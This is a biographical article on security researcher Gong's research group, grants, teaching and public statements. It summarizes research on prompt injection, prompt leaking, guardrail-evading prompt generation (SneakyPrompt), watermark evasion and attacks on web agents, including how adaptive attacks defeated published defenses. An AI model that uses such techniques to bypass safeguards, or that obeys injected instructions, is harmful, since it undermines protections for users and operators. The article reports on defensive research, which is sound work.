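*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested DataSentinel on requests meant to make an application reveal its hidden instructions, and DataSentinel caught only 38.3%. Liu and colleagues had reported that it caught every example of one such attack, but that attack hijacked the model, whereas many of the newer requests simply ask for the instructions. This later result is easier to excuse because DataSentinel's training had not prepared it for those requests.

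Prompt injection remained an unsolved problem in 2026. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defenses, included PISanitizer, which is designed to neutralize injected instructions before the LLM acts on them. The Combined Attack, the strongest in the group's 2023 benchmark, succeeded against PISanitizer 4% of the time, but an attack that adjusted its strategy to the defense succeeded 86% of the time.

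## Research group, grants and public statements

Gong's current and former students are first authors on *AttriGuard*, *FLTrust*, *BadEncoder* and *DataSentinel*. The first author of a computer science paper has usually done most of the work, so much of the research published under Gong's name is also his students'. Their dissertation topics reflect his change of research direction a few years after the papers do.

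### Doctoral graduates and a postdoc

On his Iowa State page, Gong listed four doctoral students: Binghui Wang, Chao-Chun Cheng, Xiaoyu Cao and Jinyuan Jia. Wang and Cheng earned their degrees at Iowa State, while Cao and Jia finished at Duke. Duke University's *Current Group Members* page, which Gong maintains himself, lists their dissertation titles and later jobs.

Wang was the first to graduate, in 2019, and became an assistant professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Wang's dissertation was on collective classification, which labels all the members of a network together instead of judging each one separately. SybilSCAR, on which Wang was first author, uses this method.

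Cheng graduated in 2020 and became a research scientist at Meta. Gong supervised Cheng jointly with Yong Guan, an Iowa State colleague, on a subject quite different from the rest of the group's work. Cheng's program, EviHunter, identifies the evidence that Android apps leave on a phone, either by analyzing an app's code or by running the app and tracking the data. The same collaboration produced the 2018 SADFE best paper, according to Duke University's *Other Projects*.

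Cao and Jinyuan Jia both finished in 2022. Cao, the first author of *FLTrust*, wrote about attacks on federated learning and defenses against them, and also went to Meta. Jia wrote about using adversarial examples to protect privacy, the idea behind AttriGuard. Jia had already published *BadEncoder* by then, so the dissertation title was a poor guide to Jia's later work. Gong's list gives Jia's job as assistant professor at Penn State, but Jia first spent almost a year as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

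Minghong Fang began working with Gong as a doctoral student and was a postdoc with him from 2022 to 2024. Fang was the first author of the group's 2018 and 2020 papers on poisoning recommender systems and the second author of *FLTrust*. After the postdoc, the University of Louisville hired Fang as an assistant professor.

Hongbin Liu graduated in 2025 with a dissertation called *Towards Safe and Secure Generative AI Systems* and joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist. The dissertation was the group's first with "generative AI" in its title and came two years after the group posted its first paper on prompt injection.

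Three of these six people became professors. The other three, all among Gong's five doctoral graduates, went to large technology companies, whereas Gong had stayed in academia for the freedom to do slower research. Those companies also make systems that the group has attacked or criticized. *BadEncoder* succeeded against a copy of a Google model, and the group found that Meta's PromptGuard raised far too many false alarms.

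### Younger students and current members

Gong also publishes with students who have not started a doctorate. Duke University lists four of his master's students and five of his undergraduates who went on to PhD programs. Three of the undergraduates stayed at Duke, and the other students went to Georgia Tech, Northwestern, Penn State, UCLA and the National University of Singapore.

Some of them did substantial research first. Jinghuai Zhang, who finished a master's degree in 2023 and moved to UCLA, co-wrote *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023). The paper is about getting past detectors that look for watermarks, which are hidden signals marking an image as AI-generated. Zedian Shao, who moved to Georgia Tech in 2025, was second author on the group's critical evaluation of prompt injection defenses. Yupei Liu finished a master's degree in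 2022 and became a software engineer at MathWorks, but was still first author on *DataSentinel* three years later.

The group's newer doctoral students, including Yuqi Jia, the second author of *DataSentinel*, work mainly on prompt injection. Reachal Wang, who publishes as Ruiqi Wang, was a second-year PhD student of Gong's around the end of 2025 and was studying attacks on LLM applications and agents (programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks). *ObliInjection*, a paper by Wang, Jia and Gong on one such attack, had just been accepted for NDSS 2026.

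Xilong Wang, one of the undergraduates who stayed at Duke, also appears to have joined the group. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), on which Gong was the last author, extended prompt injection to agents that use websites on a person's behalf.

### Grants

Duke University lists ten grants for Gong. Six fund research on the security of networks or machine learning, and as principal investigator on each of these six, he leads the work at his university.

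| Subject | Funder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based security analytics (CAREER) | National Science Foundation | 2018–2026 |
| Robust machine learning systems | National Science Foundation | 2019–2024 |
| Provably secure machine learning | Army Research Office | 2021–2025 |
| Secure federated learning | National Science Foundation | 2022–2026 |
| Protecting recommender systems from poisoning | National Science Foundation | 2022–2026 |
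| Securing LLMs against prompt injection | National Science Foundation | 2025–2029 |

Gong won his CAREER grant at Iowa State, where the project began on March 15, 2018, according to CPS-VO's *CAREER*, an entry in an online archive of research projects. The grant evidently moved with him to Duke University. Duke's *CAREER* lists a start date of March 1, 2019, four months before he arrived, and an end date of February 2026. Sager and Benda reported in an Iowa State news story that the grant was meant to end in 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF) probably gave him more time without more money, as it often does for researchers.

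Gong's research was changing when he wrote the CAREER plan. Part of the plan continued his work on fake accounts. Detectors such as SybilSCAR assume that linked accounts are usually either both genuine or both fake, and Gong proposed methods that would depend less on this assumption. He also planned to look for malicious web addresses and fraudulent orders in online shops.

In the rest of the plan, Gong proposed to study how an attacker could evade the detectors and what each move would cost, and then to look for defenses, including adding noise to the network. Wang and Gong carried out some of this in their 2019 attack, which assigned costs to different kinds of links. Gong was therefore planning to study attacks on machine learning a year before he had a grant with "machine learning" in its title.

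Sager and Benda's explanation of the project made detection sound easier than it is. They described a Facebook network in which a malicious account is a lone point because no friendships lead to it. But fake accounts can have many links to one another and to real users, as they did in the group's Twitter data. Gong came closer to the difficulty when he said in the story that security research often faces "a determined hacker who can adjust their attacks to our defenses."

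Gong's grants came later than his papers on the same topics. He published his first poisoning attack on recommender systems in 2017 and received the grant to protect them in 2022. The delay was about two years for both federated learning (2020 to 2022) and prompt injection (2023 to 2025). Such delays are normal because reviewers want evidence that an applicant can do the work, and the review takes months. Gong's grants reflect his turn to machine learning from 2019 and to LLMs from 2025, in both cases about two years after his papers do.

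Grants can fund research on subjects that emerged after they were awarded. The NSF's record of *DataSentinel*, by Liu and colleagues, lists four awards that supported the work. Three of the award numbers begin with 21 and one with 19, which normally stand for the fiscal year. If so, all four awards predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the grants that funded this prizewinning paper on prompt injection are very unlikely to have mentioned the subject.

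The grant that covers prompt injection runs from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2029, according to Duke University's *Collaborative Research*. Penn State is a partner. *Collaborative Research* does not name the Penn State investigator, but the obvious candidate is Jinyuan Jia, who works there and has co-written most of the group's papers on prompt injection.

Penn State's *Collaborative Research* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types a command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name, and a badly built website runs the command. LLM applications have a similar weakness because they also mix instructions with data. The researchers plan to develop ways to prevent attacks, detect them and trace them to their source, and to release their software with a tutorial.

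The comparison explains the problem well, but it may make the solution seem easier than it is. Programmers can stop most SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. An LLM receives both as text, and StruQ's attempt to restore the separation failed in the group's own tests.

Gong has smaller roles in other projects. He is a senior investigator at Athena, an NSF institute for AI in computer networks funded from 2021 to 2027. He is also involved in projects on recording network traffic and on sharing graphics processors across a campus. Through Florida State University, he receives a grant for privacy-preserving machine learning in scientific research, which runs from 2026 to 2028.

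Duke University also lists the outside organizations with which Gong or an immediate family member has reported activities, including the financial company Fidelity, the research funder Schmidt Sciences and several universities. Duke does not describe the activities, so the list is not evidence that any of these organizations influenced his research.

### Teaching and professional service

Gong taught Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings in spring 2023 and fall 2024, according to Duke University. In spring 2025 he added a course on generative AI. According to the course page, *ECE 590* (Gong, 2025), students read research papers before each class, led a lecture in small groups and completed a project worth half the grade. The course began with how the models work, then covered topics such as watermarks, prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safety rules).

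For one class, the students read the papers on StruQ and SecAlign, and Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley, the first author of both, spoke to them. In May, soon after the course ended, Gong and his co-authors published the evaluation in which their attacks defeated both defenses. Its first author was Yuqi Jia, the course's teaching assistant.

In the slides for a later edition of the course, apparently from spring 2026, Gong moved language models ahead of image generators and added agents to the outline. Students had to find at least three strengths and three weaknesses in every paper they read and disclose any use of AI in their comments.

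In a lecture called *Defenses against Prompt Injection*, Gong divided defenses into prevention, detection and localization. The simplest way to prevent an attack is to change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's instruction after the data. Another way is to retrain the model, as StruQ and SecAlign do. Localization means finding the injected text, as PromptLocate does.

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where a committee of researchers chooses the papers. According to Duke University's *Professional Services*, Gong has served on the committees of all four leading security conferences, including NDSS every year from 2019 to 2024. In 2022 he chaired the committee for the machine learning and security track at one of them, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). He has also been an associate editor of the journal *IEEE Transactions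 on Dependable and Secure Computing* since October 2023. Chairs and editors have more influence than ordinary reviewers over which papers are accepted, and these jobs usually go to people whose judgment other researchers trust.

### Public statements

Gong gives interviews only occasionally, mostly to his own universities. His comments are nearly always about a specific kind of attack. When he joined Duke in 2019, he told the university that hackers are "always motivated to follow emerging technologies", both to find new weaknesses and to get new tools.

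Gong's longest comments on AI's harms appeared in Duke's engineering magazine on October 15, 2024. Miller (2024), in *AI is on a Runaway Cybersecurity Train*, contrasted attacks on cars and face scanners, which were still largely theoretical, with harm that was already happening. Gong gave the example of image generators, which people were using to make child sexual abuse material and fake pornographic pictures of real people. He said the generators' safeguards were "not robust or secure enough" and that an attacker could get around them by slightly changing a request.

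Gong knew this from his own research. He co-authored *SneakyPrompt*, an automated method for finding such changes, and later assigned the paper in his generative AI course. A more recent paper from his group, listed on his ACL Anthology page, describes an LLM trained to write prompts that get unsafe requests past safety guardrails. Gong and his co-authors tested it against five guardrails and reported that it worked.

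He also told Miller that the field needed much more research but that "research alone is not going to be enough." Miller took this as a call for legislation. Gong's next quoted remark, "The law always comes after the new technology," supports that reading, but it is about timing, and he did not propose or endorse any particular law. These remarks are the closest he is known to have come to a public position on AI regulation.

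In June 2026, after attackers hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support agent, Gong told *MIT Technology Review* that attackers would increasingly target AI itself. The Instagram case was an example of what he had been warning about since 2019, though as a researcher who studies such attacks, he has an interest in making that prediction. The following month, Duke quoted him in a story about job applicants who hide instructions to an LLM in their résumés.

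Gong has made no known public statement on whether AI could cause human extinction, or on alignment in the broad sense of making very capable systems pursue the goals their makers intend. His generative AI course covers alignment in a narrower sense, with readings on training language models on human preferences and on why safety training is easy to defeat when it mainly affects the first few words of a model's answer.
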